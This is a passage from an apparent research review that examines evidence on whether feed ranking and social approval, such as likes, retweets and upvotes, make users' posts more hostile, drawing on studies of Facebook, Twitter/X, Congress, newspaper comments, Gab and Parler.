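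The Polish estimate is among the most direct evidence in the documents that authors adapt to a ranking system. But it is the recollection of a party's social media team, which had an interest in blaming Facebook for the tone of its own posts. Professional campaigners also study their audience figures more closely than most users do, so their response is weak evidence of how ordinary users respond.

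Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a "like"*, report that from 2017 Facebook gave each reaction emoji, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like in its ranking. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook lowered the angry face's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its staff found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, with no drop in activity or time spent on the site.

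An angry-face reaction, like a quote post, is ambiguous. It usually expresses agreement with the poster when it appears under a news story about cruelty to animals, but under a slur it may express disgust with the author. Facebook's formula counted both as reasons to show the post to more people.

The company rejected the broader charge, telling the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing long before Facebook existed. It also said it worked to reduce the spread of posts with unusually many angry reactions. After Haugen testified to the US Senate in October 2021, Zuckerberg called it illogical to suggest that Facebook deliberately pushed angry content for profit, because advertisers don't want their adverts next to it.

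The first reply addresses a stronger claim than the one in the documents. Ranking could have made posts angrier without causing polarisation, which has many other sources. Zuckerberg's point about intentions is also compatible with the documents, since they describe an unplanned side effect. But they do suggest that managers were slow to give up the benefits. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg resisted extending one proposed fix to all kinds of content if it would noticeably reduce meaningful social interactions, the measure that his researchers were questioning.

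### What code and leaks leave out

The weights are the easiest part of a ranking system to publish and in some ways the least informative. In the worked example, the same weights can favour either post, depending on the predictions. A trained model makes those predictions from records of what each user has done, and the 2023 release included neither the model nor the records. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, has since told TechCrunch that outsiders can now run the ranker themselves. They still lack the private histories of hundreds of millions of users, so they cannot rebuild the feeds those people saw.

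Outsiders also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026, Musk promised to invite independent reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Mick could not confirm that the penalty for posts that fish for replies was in force, because the public code omitted the last switch that controls it. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* expresses doubt that publishing part of the system would settle accusations of bias, partly because Grok's role in choosing posts remained unclear.

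Frequent changes to the ranking formula also make research harder. The weight on "not interested" had five different values between August and early December 2026. Researchers who followed users over those months would have observed the effects of several formulas, and would need the dates of the changes to interpret their results.

The effects of changing a ranking formula are also hard to predict from the formula itself. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 system in a simulation and tried other sets of weights. The new weights did little to reduce the advantage of tweets from unreliable sources, and some increased it. A rule that held a tweet back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes did help. The simulation concerned misinformation, and the same rule might do harm with hostile posts, because an insult can easily attract enough replies to meet the threshold.

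Leaked documents avoid some of these problems, because Facebook's staff could change the real feed and watch what happened. But Haugen chose which documents to copy, and many were memos that employees had written to win an internal argument. The memos often gave a result without the sample size or method, and outsiders can't rerun the tests. To measure how much ranking adds to the hostility people see, researchers need data on real feeds, as in the research described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

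## Whether hostile posts receive more likes, shares and replies

The first claim in the proposed loop is that hostile posts draw more engagement than mild ones. The evidence is strongest for politicians and news outlets, whose followers mostly agree with them. It is weaker for other users, and in the largest cross-country comparison the most toxic posts got fewer likes.

### Moral and emotional words

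Much of this research began with *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017), which measured "moral-emotional" language rather than toxicity. The researchers collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. In each tweet they counted the words, such as "hate", that appear in both a dictionary of moral terms and a dictionary of emotional ones. Each additional word was associated with about 20% more retweets, after they adjusted for factors such as the tweet author's follower count. At that rate, a tweet with three such words would get about 1.7 times as many retweets as a tweet with none (1.2³).

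They called this effect moral contagion. It covers much more than hostility, since "compassion" is also a moral-emotional word. The results for positive and negative words varied by topic.

| Topic | All moral-emotional words | Negative words | Positive words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | +19% | +19% | +9% (borderline) |
| Same-sex marriage | +17% | −13% | +92% |
| Climate change | +24% | +31% | +3% (not significant) |

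Most people tweeting about same-sex marriage at the time were celebrating it, and negative words reduced retweets. Angry tweets also got fewer retweets on that topic, but more on climate change. People may have shared whatever matched the mood of their own side. On gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words increased retweets more among the poster's political allies than among opponents.

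Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced these results from the original data but found the effect in only two of six other collections of tweets. In one of those two, about Covid-19, the effect disappeared when they added the original study's controls. In tweets about #MeToo, each moral-emotional word was associated with 9% fewer retweets.

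Burton and colleagues also ran a deliberately absurd test by counting the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. Tweets with more of these letters got more retweets in four of the six collections, and in five of the six the letters predicted retweets better than moral-emotional words alone did. Length may be part of the reason, because a longer tweet contains more of every letter and has room to say more. Longer tweets also contain more moral-emotional words. When the researchers tried many defensible combinations of controls and exclusions, the estimated effect of those words could change from positive to negative.

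Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) responded in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* with a preregistered replication on 849,266 messages. Each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more shares. Their meta-analysis of 27 studies from five laboratories put the figure at 12%. The topics in the replication included Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court and the death of George Floyd, according to Hendrix (2021) in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*.

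The reply makes it hard to dismiss the correlation as a fluke of three topics, but it does not answer the other objection, that a correlation can recur many times without the words causing anyone to share. The 12% is also an average across topics that may differ greatly. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025), a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional wording helped posts spread when people blamed individuals for a problem. On questions of governance, the effect weakened or even reversed.

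Better measurement has not settled the size of the effect. Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, used a language model to find moral content in the nine collections of tweets from the 2017 and 2021 studies. Moral tweets got significantly more retweets in seven of them, and more than three times as many in the Covid-19 collection. These results may not be directly comparable with the dictionary results, though they seem far larger, because the dictionary results give the effect of one extra word and the model appears to classify whole tweets. Moral content also includes praise and appeals for kindness, so even a firm result would be weak evidence about insults.

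### Posts about political opponents

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, came closer to measuring hostility. They analysed 2.73 million Twitter and Facebook posts by US news outlets and members of Congress, and counted words that referred to the other political side, such as the names of its politicians or labels like "leftist". Each such word was associated with 67% more shares (41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress). Each moral-emotional word was associated with 10% more, and words about the author's own side had no reliable effect.

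A post can name an opponent without attacking them. For example, one of the most shared posts from liberal outlets simply reported that President Trump had been impeached. Trump's fame does not fully explain the result, because each party label, counted separately from politicians' names, was associated with 91% more shares.

Facebook's emoji reactions provide better evidence of animosity. Each word about the other side more than doubled the number of angry faces a post received, while words about the poster's own side were associated with 57% more "love" reactions. Words about opponents also brought more laughing faces and more comments. Rathje and colleagues could not see who had reacted, but the shares and laughter probably came mostly from people who enjoyed seeing the other side criticised. The comments could have come from either side.

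Facebook's ranking may also have inflated the figures. Most of the news outlets' posts dated from 2018 to 2020, and for much of that time Facebook ranked posts higher if they drew comments and angry reactions. Posts about opponents drew these responses and so reached more people, which may explain some of their additional shares.

### Toxic tweets by members of Congress

In *Insult Politics in the Age of Social Media*, Motte (2025) measured toxicity directly in 3 million tweets that members of Congress posted between June 2017 and December 2022. The main estimates use about 670,000 of these tweets, by 386 members, because they rely on language-model labels, which Motte produced only for tweets by House representatives from January 2019 to November 2020.

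Motte compared tweets that the same politician posted in the same week, so the result can't be explained by a politician's fame or by a scandal that made everything they wrote that week more popular. Motte also accounted for each tweet's topic and whether it was critical, sarcastic or emotional, to separate a rude tone as far as possible from the substance of a complaint. A tweet counted as toxic if it scored above 0.26 on Perspective. That is a low cut-off, but members of Congress are mild by Twitter's standards, and their average score was 0.05.

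Toxic tweets got about 17% more likes, and an earlier study of Congress by Frimer and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. The average tweet in Motte's comparison got about 750 likes, so 17% more would be roughly 125 extra likes. But a few viral tweets raise that average. The median tweet in the full collection got 24 likes, so 17% more would be only about four.

Retweets rose by about 14%, quotes by 15% and replies by 17%. Toxic tweets therefore seem to have drawn similar increases in approval and argument, although Motte did not check how many replies were hostile.

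The size of the premium depends heavily on the definition of toxicity. When Motte used the language model's toxicity labels, which exclude respectful criticism, the premium fell to about 5%. The model labelled 7% of tweets as toxic, whereas fewer than 5% passed the Perspective cut-off, so the model's toxic group probably included milder tweets, which may explain the smaller premium. Raising the Perspective cut-off increased the premium, which supports this explanation.

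The number of likes also depended on the target. Toxic tweets about individuals got about 21% more likes than non-toxic tweets, while those about social groups got 6% more and those about policies 5% more. Either of the two smaller differences could be due to chance. The estimate for social groups is imprecise because few toxic tweets attacked them, and it doesn't clearly show that Twitter users rewarded politicians for anything close to hate speech.

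Motte sorted members of Congress by how toxic their tweets were in the first six months of each two-year Congress, then measured how many extra likes their toxic tweets got over the remaining 18 months. Only members in the less toxic half got more likes for toxic tweets.

Motte concludes that insults lose their value with overuse. That is plausible, but the result comes from comparing different politicians, not from tracking individual politicians as they became more toxic. Politicians who constantly insult people may instead have attracted followers who like everything they post, insulting or not.

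On either reading, likes do not explain well why the most toxic members continue. Under the learning formula described earlier, an author has a reason to choose hostility only if hostile posts earn more likes than mild ones, and for these members they did not. Likes might still explain how some of them started. Motte suggests that these members may have other aims, such as mobilising their core supporters. In the week after a representative's most toxic days, the share of voters intending to vote for them rose by 2.4 percentage points, but this gain was also smaller for habitually toxic members.

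### Toxic posts by other users

Falkenberg, Zollo and colleagues (2024), in *Patterns of partisan toxicity and engagement reveal the common structure of online political communication*, studied tweets in which one politically engaged user mentioned another, in nine countries including Turkey, Poland and the United States. The tweets came from a record of every public tweet posted over 24 hours in September 2022. The most toxic tenth of these tweets got fewer likes than the rest in every country, although the difference in Germany could be due to chance. Toxic tweets that mentioned accounts outside politics also got fewer likes.

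Tweets that mentioned someone from the opposing camp were more toxic than tweets that mentioned an ally, and got fewer likes everywhere except Canada, where the difference was not significant. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rathje and colleagues, who found that references to opponents brought more shares, because the two studies counted different things. A senator who criticises the other party is addressing the senator's own followers, while someone who tags an opponent is often talking to that opponent, perhaps in a reply that few allies will see.

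The result also has some weaknesses as evidence about what readers like. The data captured each tweet about ten minutes after it was posted, when between 66% and 78% had no likes, so they missed any likes that came later. Falkenberg and colleagues also compared tweets by different people, and toxic users may have fewer followers. They add that Twitter may have removed toxic tweets or shown them to fewer people. Still, the finding is not limited to Twitter, since toxic answers also received fewer likes overall on a Japanese question-and-answer site.

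*Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations* (2025) found a different pattern among accounts that governments run covertly. Accounts that had posted anything toxic averaged 1.70 likes per post, compared with 0.95 for the others, and got more retweets but slightly fewer replies. An account that posts more has more chances to post something toxic, so the difference may partly reflect how active each account was. The accounts may also have liked one another's posts. Among individual posts, toxic ones got about three times as much engagement as non-toxic ones in Russian operations, but less in operations from Honduras and Saudi Arabia.

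Replies are harder to interpret than likes, as *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (Salehabadi, Groggel and colleagues, 2021) shows. The study examined 85,389 Twitter conversations from April 2020, each consisting of a tweet and its direct replies. After controls, conversations with at least one toxic tweet were about 2.7 tweets longer than the others. Among these toxic conversations, however, those with a higher share of toxic tweets were shorter.

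Salehabadi and colleagues suggest that a little toxicity may draw people in while a lot puts them off. They also acknowledge that longer conversations have more chances to include a toxic tweet. About 11% of all the tweets were toxic, so if toxic tweets were spread at random, 21% of two-tweet conversations would contain at least one, compared with 69% of ten-tweet conversations. One toxic tweet also makes up half of a two-tweet conversation but only a tenth of a ten-tweet one. Both findings could therefore appear even if toxicity had no effect on whether anyone replied.

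The study also left out tweets that got no replies, so it cannot show whether toxic tweets are more likely to be ignored. When a conversation in the study continued after its first toxic tweet, the next reply was non-toxic about three times out of four. Some of those replies may have been polite objections and others friendly agreement, so they do not measure how much approval the toxic tweets received.

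### Audience taste and extra reach

None of these studies measured how many people saw each post, so like counts alone cannot show whether a post got more likes because more people saw it or because each viewer was more likely to like it. In Motte's study, toxic tweets received 17% more likes. They could have had the same number of views as other tweets, with each viewer 17% more likely to like them. Or they could have had 50% more views, with each viewer 22% less likely to like them (1.5 × 0.78 = 1.17).

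Comparing tweets by the same author does not solve this problem, because a ranking system scores each tweet separately. If an insult is shown to more people because opponents are likely to reply to it, more of the politician's supporters will see it too, and some of them will like it.

*Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a feed that recommends academic papers on the social network Bluesky, found that how often users liked or reposted a post depended strongly on how high it appeared in the feed. Academic papers are very different from hostile posts, but the same effect would help any post that a ranking system puts near the top.

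Differences in how many people see a post can also hide a preference for hostile posts. If Twitter showed toxic tweets to fewer people in September 2022, those tweets could have received fewer likes in Falkenberg and colleagues' data even if the people who saw them were more likely to like them than other tweets.

View counts would help but not be enough, because a ranking system also determines who sees a post. A hostile post shown mainly to sympathetic readers will look more popular than it would be among typical readers. To measure readers' taste separately from the effects of ranking, researchers need to show hostile and mild posts to similar people, ideally at random.

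An author who receives 17% more likes for hostile posts gets the same encouragement whether readers prefer those posts or ranking shows them to more people. But if the extra likes come from ranking, a chronological feed should reduce them, whereas if followers simply enjoy the insults, most of the extra likes would remain.

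## What users post after a hostile message is liked or shared

Researchers find it hard to test directly whether approval makes users more hostile, because rewarding people for racist messages would be unethical. They have therefore mostly compared what real users posted before and after receiving approval. Four such studies cover Twitter users who had posted abuse, members of the US Congress, newspaper commenters and people who posted hate on X. All four found more hostility after approval, but the changes appear tiny in the two largest, and the best-known study did not separate approval of hostile posts from approval of other posts. Walther, whose theory predicts these results, co-wrote two of the four studies.

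### Twitter users who had posted abuse

Jiang and colleagues released their Twitter study in October 2023 and revised it three times by the end of February 2024. They began with an existing collection of tweets from 2020 and 2021 that contained anti-immigration terms from the United States and Britain. Its creators had labelled 18,803 of the tweets as uncivil, intolerant or both, but only 8,790 of these were still available by January 2023. Some users had probably deleted or hidden their tweets, and Twitter had probably suspended others, so the most abusive users may be missing.

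The remaining tweets came from 7,566 users. The researchers downloaded up to 3,200 recent tweets from each user, 21 million in all, and ran Perspective on the 2.9 million original tweets, excluding retweets, quotes and replies. The study therefore would not detect whether approval led someone to insult more strangers in replies.

Many of the accounts looked automated, and likes cannot encourage a simple program. The main analysis therefore covers only the 2,985 users who scored 0.5 or less on a 0 to 1 scale of how bot-like their accounts were, and their roughly 1 million original tweets. A looser version, with a limit of 0.8, covers 6,665 users and 2.5 million original tweets. Both versions leave out accounts with extreme numbers of followers or reactions. The median user in the main analysis had only 557 followers and averaged one like per tweet and one retweet for every six tweets.

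USC Viterbi's *Tweeting Hate for Love* calls the people in its sample "anti-immigrant users". That label may be too strong for some of them, because a tweet could get into the original collection for profanity alone. Everyone in the sample had posted at least one such tweet, so the results cannot show whether likes would lead someone to post abuse for the first time.

### Measuring unexpected approval

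Jiang and colleagues could not ask users what reactions they expected, so they trained a neural network to predict how many likes, retweets, replies and quotes each tweet would get. The network used the tweet's text and toxicity, the author's profile, followers and connections, the average toxicity of the author's previous 50 tweets, and the average reactions to them. Its predictions explained 58% of the variation in likes, 52% in retweets, 37% in replies and 27% in quotes.

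The network also used a tweet's retweets, replies and quotes to predict its likes, so "more likes than expected" doesn't necessarily mean more than the tweet's author expected. A tweet with hundreds of likes and hundreds of retweets might not count as a surprise, although it would surely surprise an author who was used to one like.

The researchers then looked for "anchor tweets", whose reactions differed from the prediction by more than two standard deviations. They thought users might not notice smaller differences, and a threshold of three standard deviations would leave too few tweets to study. For each anchor tweet, they subtracted the average toxicity of the user's previous 50 tweets from the average toxicity of the next 50. If a user averaged 0.200 before the anchor tweet and 0.204 after it, the change was +0.004. They repeated this with windows of 30 and 80 tweets.

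Finally, they compared the changes after unexpectedly many reactions with the changes after unexpectedly few. The table gives the number of anchor tweets for the 50-tweet window and the direction of the result.

| Reaction | Anchor tweets with too few | Anchor tweets with too many | Later toxicity after too many, compared with too few | Windows with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
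| Likes | 8,962 | 15,835 | Higher | 50 and 80 tweets |
| Retweets | 16,969 | 63,779 | Higher | 30, 50 and 80 tweets |
| Replies | 16,496 | 30,743 | Lower | 30 and 50 tweets |
| Quotes | 2,462 | 52,279 | No clear difference | None |

The results for likes and retweets both fit Walther's theory. When a tweet got more of both than expected, toxicity rose about twice as much as when it got more than expected of only one. When it got fewer of both than expected, toxicity fell further than when it got fewer than expected of only one.

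Jiang and colleagues describe replies as probable disapproval. They did not have the text of the replies, but their method gives this some support. The network predicted replies partly from likes and retweets, so an unexpectedly high number of replies means many replies for a tweet with that many likes. This often happens when readers dislike what someone has said.

The number of quotes by itself made no difference to users' later toxicity, perhaps because supportive and mocking quotes cancelled each other out. The researchers therefore looked at the number of likes and retweets per quote. Users became more toxic after tweets that received unexpectedly many likes or retweets per quote than after tweets that received unexpectedly few.

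Retweets gave the most consistent results. They were the only reaction linked to the toxicity of a user's worst tweet. After unexpectedly many retweets, the most toxic of the next 50 tweets tended to be worse than the most toxic of the previous 50, and after unexpectedly few it tended to be milder. This fits the theory's prediction that approval makes people more extreme. The retweet result also held for all five Perspective scores the researchers tried, including identity attacks, the closest of the five to hate speech. The result for likes held only for toxicity, insults and profanity, and the insult and toxicity scores are almost the same measure (they correlate at 0.95). The study is therefore better evidence of a link between likes and rudeness than of a link between likes and hate.

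Jiang and colleagues suggest that a retweet is more flattering than a like because the reader wants their own followers to see the message. But a retweet also brings strangers to a tweet, and arguing with them could make its author more hostile even without any approval. Users who got unexpectedly many replies became less toxic, which counts against arguments as the explanation.

### The size of the changes

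In their abstract, Jiang and colleagues report "a clear connection" between approval and later toxicity. The connection is statistically significant, but the changes are minute, and they acknowledge that the effects are small. The table gives some of the average changes over 50 tweets, on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1.

| Reaction | Sample | Change after fewer than expected | Change after more than expected |
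|---|---|---|---|
| Retweets per quote | Main | −0.0019 | +0.0005 |
| Likes per quote | Main | −0.0007 | +0.0005 |
| Likes | Looser | −0.0014 | +0.0002 |
| Quotes | Looser | +0.0008 | +0.0001 |

A rise of 0.0005 in the average score is equivalent to one tweet in every thousand scoring 0.6 instead of 0.1 while the rest stay the same, a change no follower would notice. A fall of 0.0019 is equivalent to about four tweets per thousand scoring 0.1 instead of 0.6.

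When success is measured by retweets per quote, most of the difference comes from the fall in toxicity after disappointing tweets, not the rise after successful ones. For retweets alone, the change was also much larger after disappointing tweets. The significance tests compare the two groups with each other, not with zero, so they show that users' toxicity changed differently after praise than after disappointment, but not that praise made anyone more toxic. It would be fairer to say that people tone it down when they get too few retweets than that likes make them hateful. The fall in toxicity also counts against the need-threat account, which predicts that people who feel ignored will lash out.

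The averages may be small partly because the effect of a single tweet wears off. In the learning formula described earlier, with a learning rate of 0.2, about a tenth of the original shift remains after ten more tweets with the usual number of likes. Averaged over 50 tweets, the effect would also be about a tenth of its initial size, so an immediate jump of 0.005 would appear as 0.0005. Users who received steady praise for months could change much more.

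However, if the effect wore off that quickly, it would be easiest to see in the shortest window. The result for replies fits this, because it was significant over 30 and 50 tweets but not 80. Likes showed the opposite pattern, with no significant result over 30 tweets. Jiang and colleagues suggest that likes are a weak signal that works gradually, which is possible, but they proposed this after seeing the results.

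### How firm the result is

The significance tests probably make the results look firmer than they are. The 63,779 tweets with unexpectedly many retweets came from 2,022 users, or about 32 each. Each comparison uses 100 surrounding tweets, but the average user in the sample had written only about 335 original tweets, so the same tweets appear in many comparisons. The study's Mann-Whitney tests treat every comparison as independent, so one user who grew angrier during an election could count dozens of times.

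The two groups also differ in their members. Only 1,062 users had any tweets with unexpectedly few retweets, so at least 960 of the 2,022 users in the other group are missing from this one. Each change is measured within one user's posts, but comparing the changes between groups partly compares different kinds of user.

The looser sample also casts doubt on how the study identified disappointing tweets. It includes most or all of the users in the main sample and more than twice as many tweets, yet the number of tweets with unexpectedly few retweets dropped from 16,969 to 67. The number with unexpectedly few replies dropped from 16,496 to 4, all by the same user. The researchers had trained a new network on the larger sample, and the spread of its errors was different. Whether a tweet counted as a disappointment therefore depended heavily on which other users were in the data, although their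 inclusion would not affect how the tweet's author felt. The largest effect in the study, the fall in toxicity after too few retweets, relies on this category. In the looser sample, toxicity rose after too few retweets, but 67 tweets are too few to conclude anything.

The reactions also have no timestamps. Jiang and colleagues assume that most likes arrive before the author has written another 30 to 80 tweets. This is reasonable for someone who tweets twice a day, but less so for someone who tweets every few minutes. As in any before-and-after comparison, an outside event could also have increased both the likes and the hostility.

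### Likes for hostile tweets or for any tweet

Summarising the study in The Conversation's *Online likes for toxic social media posts prompt more and more hateful messages*, Walther wrote that when users' "toxic tweets" got unusually many likes, their later messages were even more toxic. But the method Jiang and colleagues describe did not require an anchor tweet to be toxic. It could be about anything, and its toxicity was one of the inputs to the network that predicted its likes. Walther's article appeared in December 2023, before the later revisions, so he may have been describing an earlier version of the analysis.

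The distinction matters because the theory is about approval of hateful messages. Under the learning formula, unexpected likes for a mild tweet should encourage more mild tweets. If most of the anchor tweets were mild, the formula would predict a fall in toxicity after them.

Two explanations could reconcile the results with the theory. Perspective misses veiled hate, so some tweets with low scores may have been hostile in ways that the author's followers recognised and liked. Approval for any tweet might also make users feel that they have a friendly audience and can speak more freely. This second explanation differs from the one Walther proposed, and it affects Jiang's suggestion to USC Viterbi that platforms could disable likes on hateful tweets. If approval of harmless tweets also makes people more hostile, disabling those likes would remove only part of the encouragement.

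A more direct test would compare each author's hostile tweets that received many likes with those that received few. In 2021, Brady and colleagues instead ran experiments on moral outrage.

### Members of Congress

Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, came closer to testing whether people learn that hostility is rewarded. They collected 1.3 million original tweets from 2009 to 2019 by 841 of the 1,003 people who served in Congress in that period. They measured incivility with Perspective's toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 100. A 2019 tweet in which Representative Kevin Hern accused Virginia's governor of "endorsing infanticide" scored 47.6, while one by Senator John Barrasso about the cost of the Green New Deal scored 6.4. The scores correlated at 0.63 with human ratings of incivility, a more encouraging result than Gervais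 and colleagues got when they tried to identify uncivil tweets with Perspective.

The average score rose by 23% in ten years, from 11.8 to 14.5. Some of the rise happened because uncivil politicians replaced civil ones, but individual politicians also became less civil, by about a quarter of a point per year. Incivility did not rise in speeches on the floor of Congress between 1995 and 2020, or in presidential debates between 1976 and 2016, which makes it less likely that politicians had become ruder everywhere.

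Uncivil tweets also got more approval. According to the researchers' model, a tweet with an incivility score of 100 would get 8 times as many likes and 10 times as many retweets as a tweet with a score of 0. Few tweets come near either extreme. At the same rate, a more realistic difference of ten points would bring about 23% more likes and 26% more retweets. The most uncivil tweets would have got 1.3 times as many likes as the most civil ones in 2009, and nearly 8 times as many in 2019.

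The estimated rise in incivility shrank by 74% when Frimer and colleagues accounted for this growing advantage in likes, and disappeared when they accounted for the advantage in retweets. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because two things that both grew steadily for ten years often seem to explain each other, and because politicians who became less civil may have attracted followers who enjoyed it.

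Their second test used the ups and downs within each account. It had three steps:

1. Take 50 consecutive tweets by one politician and calculate how steeply the number of likes rises with incivility. This slope is the reward for being uncivil.
2. Calculate the average incivility of those 50 tweets and of the next 50.
3. Test whether the next 50 tweets are more uncivil after a high reward than after a low one, given how uncivil the politician already was.

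In symbols:

I_next = a × I_past + b × S_past + error

I is average incivility, S is the reward, and b shows whether the reward predicts later incivility. The estimate of b was 3.51 for likes (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 3.82) and 4.34 for retweets (4.05 to 4.63). Windows of 30 and 80 tweets gave similar results.

This design fits the learning formula much better than the Twitter study does, because the reward rises only when uncivil tweets do better relative to civil ones.

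The effect is probably small despite the coefficient of 3.51. If the slope uses the natural logarithm of likes (the researchers used logarithms of likes elsewhere), an eightfold advantage across the 100-point scale is a slope of about 0.02. Multiplying this by 3.51 gives 0.07. A politician whose uncivil tweets had the usual advantage would be only 0.07 points less civil over the next 50 tweets than one whose uncivil tweets had no advantage. On the 0 to 1 scale, that is 0.0007, about as small as the changes that Jiang and colleagues found. The average account had about 30 windows of 50 tweets, so the effect could add up to a noticeable change, but only if it lasted from one window to the next.

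The researchers call their method a Granger causality analysis, after a technique from economics. Despite the name, it shows only that rewards help predict later incivility, not that they cause it. For example, during a bitter fight over a Supreme Court nominee, supporters might start liking and sharing attacks a few weeks before a senator's tone hardens, and the fight could have caused both changes.

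Politicians are also unusual users because they have a professional interest in what their supporters like, and staff write some of their tweets. Even among politicians, learning from likes cannot be the whole explanation, since Motte found no extra likes for toxic tweets by the most toxic members.

### Likes that do not mean approval

Frimer and colleagues doubt that the likes reflected real approval. In supplementary studies, they asked people outside Twitter to rate tweets by members of Congress. The more likes a tweet had received, the less these people liked it. Uncivil tweets also had fewer likes per retweet than civil ones. Their explanation is that people share uncivil tweets because they are entertaining, so many more people see them, and even a small fraction of a large audience can produce many likes. A politician who looks only at like counts could wrongly conclude that insults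 are popular.

If so, authors are partly mistaken to feel encouraged, and showing them what share of viewers liked a post could reduce that encouragement. But people outside Twitter may not share the tastes of a politician's followers. Someone who knows that most readers dislike their insults might still write them for the few who like them.

### Upvotes on newspaper comments

*Social Norms and the Dynamics of Online Incivility* (Shmargad, Coe and colleagues, 2021) is a more direct test of approval for hostile messages because it looked at people who had already been uncivil. It analysed more than 6,000 comments on a newspaper's website, where readers could vote comments up or down. People who had posted an uncivil comment were more likely to post another if readers had upvoted the first one, and also if nearby comments were uncivil.

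The researchers describe upvotes as signs of what others approve of (an injunctive norm) and nearby comments as signs of what others do (a descriptive norm). The two also interacted. Repeated incivility got more upvotes when nearby comments were uncivil too, but fewer when they were not.

This complicates the idea that likes train people to be hostile. If the reward depends on the setting, commenters could learn *where* to be hostile instead of becoming more hostile in general. For example, someone might insult people under articles on immigration but stay civil under articles on gardening. A later study by the same team, *Incivility in Online Discussion as a Collective Phenomenon*, also suggests that setting matters. Rains, Coe and colleagues (2025) examined three weeks of comments on a news site and found distinct kinds of comment sequence, some with a large proportion of uncivil comments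 and others with few or none.

The results fit Walther's theory, but they fit the group norms account at least as well, because users can infer from nearby uncivil comments that incivility is acceptable, even if those comments praise no one.

The topic could explain the pattern without either account. An article about a police shooting may make readers angry enough to post several insults each and to upvote the insults they agree with. People who are often uncivil may also be better at it, and so get more upvotes without the upvotes influencing them.

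### Replies that join in

*Social Processes in the Intensification of Online Hate* (Rosen and Walther, 2025) examines replies, which can also express approval, to anti-Muslim and anti-Jewish posts on X after the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. According to Markowitz and Taylor's summary, the study looked at whether each reply was "convergent", meaning written in a similar way to the hateful post, as members of the same group tend to write, rather than at the number of replies. They report that users who received convergent replies went on to post more hate, and that likes were also followed by more hateful posts.

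The study addresses two weaknesses of the earlier Twitter research. The researchers included only hateful original posts, so the approval was for hate and not for other things the author said. They also used the text of the replies. This difference may explain why Jiang and colleagues found that users became less toxic after unexpectedly many replies, while Rosen and Walther found more hate after certain kinds of reply. If most replies to an abusive tweet are objections, a high reply count will usually indicate criticism, even though the few replies that join in the abuse encourage its author.

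However, a reply that uses similar wording may not agree with the original post. Someone who parodies a racist post will copy its style, and this may provoke the author rather than please them. The timing also makes it hard to tell whether the replies led authors to post more hate. In the weeks after 7 October, news from Israel and Gaza gave people new reasons for anger almost every day. Someone could have posted hate one day, received similar replies that evening and posted more hate the next day, all in response to the same events. A fair comparison would need authors who posted similar messages on the same day but received different replies.

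## Mixed and contrary results from Gab and Parler

The two studies that tested Walther's theory on Gab and Parler did not reproduce the Twitter result. On Gab, people became less toxic after receiving likes, while on Parler, upvotes on a hateful post had little or no link to what the same person posted next. Both platforms ought to have been good places to see approval encourage hate. They moderated very little, so hateful posts stayed up long enough to collect reactions, and many readers shared the posters' views.

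### Likes and dislikes on Gab

Walther tested his theory on Gab with Yukun Yang, Robin Lange and Yidi Zhang in *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness* (December 2025). They took 1,000 hateful posts and measured the toxicity of the same users' later posts, about 1.2 million messages in all. They also recorded whether written replies affirmed or rejected the hate, which Jiang and colleagues could not do on Twitter.

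| Response to the hateful post | Toxicity of the author's later posts |
|---|---|
| Likes | Lower in the short term |
| Affirming replies | Lower in the short term |
| No response at all | Lower in the short term |
| Dislikes | Higher in the next original post and over the next three months |

Toxicity should have risen after likes and affirming replies according to the social approval theory, and after silence according to the need-threat account. It fell in all three cases. Yang and colleagues, including Walther, who proposed the social approval theory, conclude that their results challenge both ideas.

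Toxicity rose only after dislikes, the reverse of what the simple learning formula predicts. Retaliation is a more likely explanation, and there is other evidence that criticism can backfire. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* found that toxic replies made hateful users more likely to stay hostile in the same discussion. A 2025 study of 25 million news comments states a similar conclusion in its title, *Negative Feedback Fuels Hate Speech*.

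Walther's theory might still explain the results for dislikes. It predicts more hate after disapproval if onlookers also show approval. Likes were common on Gab, so many of the disliked posts probably had some. A proper test would compare disliked posts with and without likes, but this would be difficult with 1,000 posts because dislikes were rare. If, hypothetically, 50 of the posts had dislikes, the result would depend on at most 50 authors, however much each later wrote.

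The result for likes may depend on how researchers count them. Markowitz and Taylor cite an earlier conference version of the Gab study, in which the number of likes was not significantly linked to the toxicity of the author's next post or of posts over the next three months. Both results could be true if toxicity falls after liked posts in general, but by the same amount after one like as after fifty. In that case, the likes may not have caused the fall.

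### Upvotes on Parler

Markowitz and Taylor used far more data, 111 million messages that 4 million people posted on Parler between August 2018 and January 2021. They counted a message as hateful if it contained any of 1,599 terms that disparage a group, and 3.7 million messages did. To check the list, they had the language model GPT-4o rate 1,000 messages for hate on a scale from 1 to 6. Messages with a listed term averaged 2.4 and the others 1.5. A rating of 2 means mildly derogatory, so most of the messages they counted as hateful were probably not extreme.

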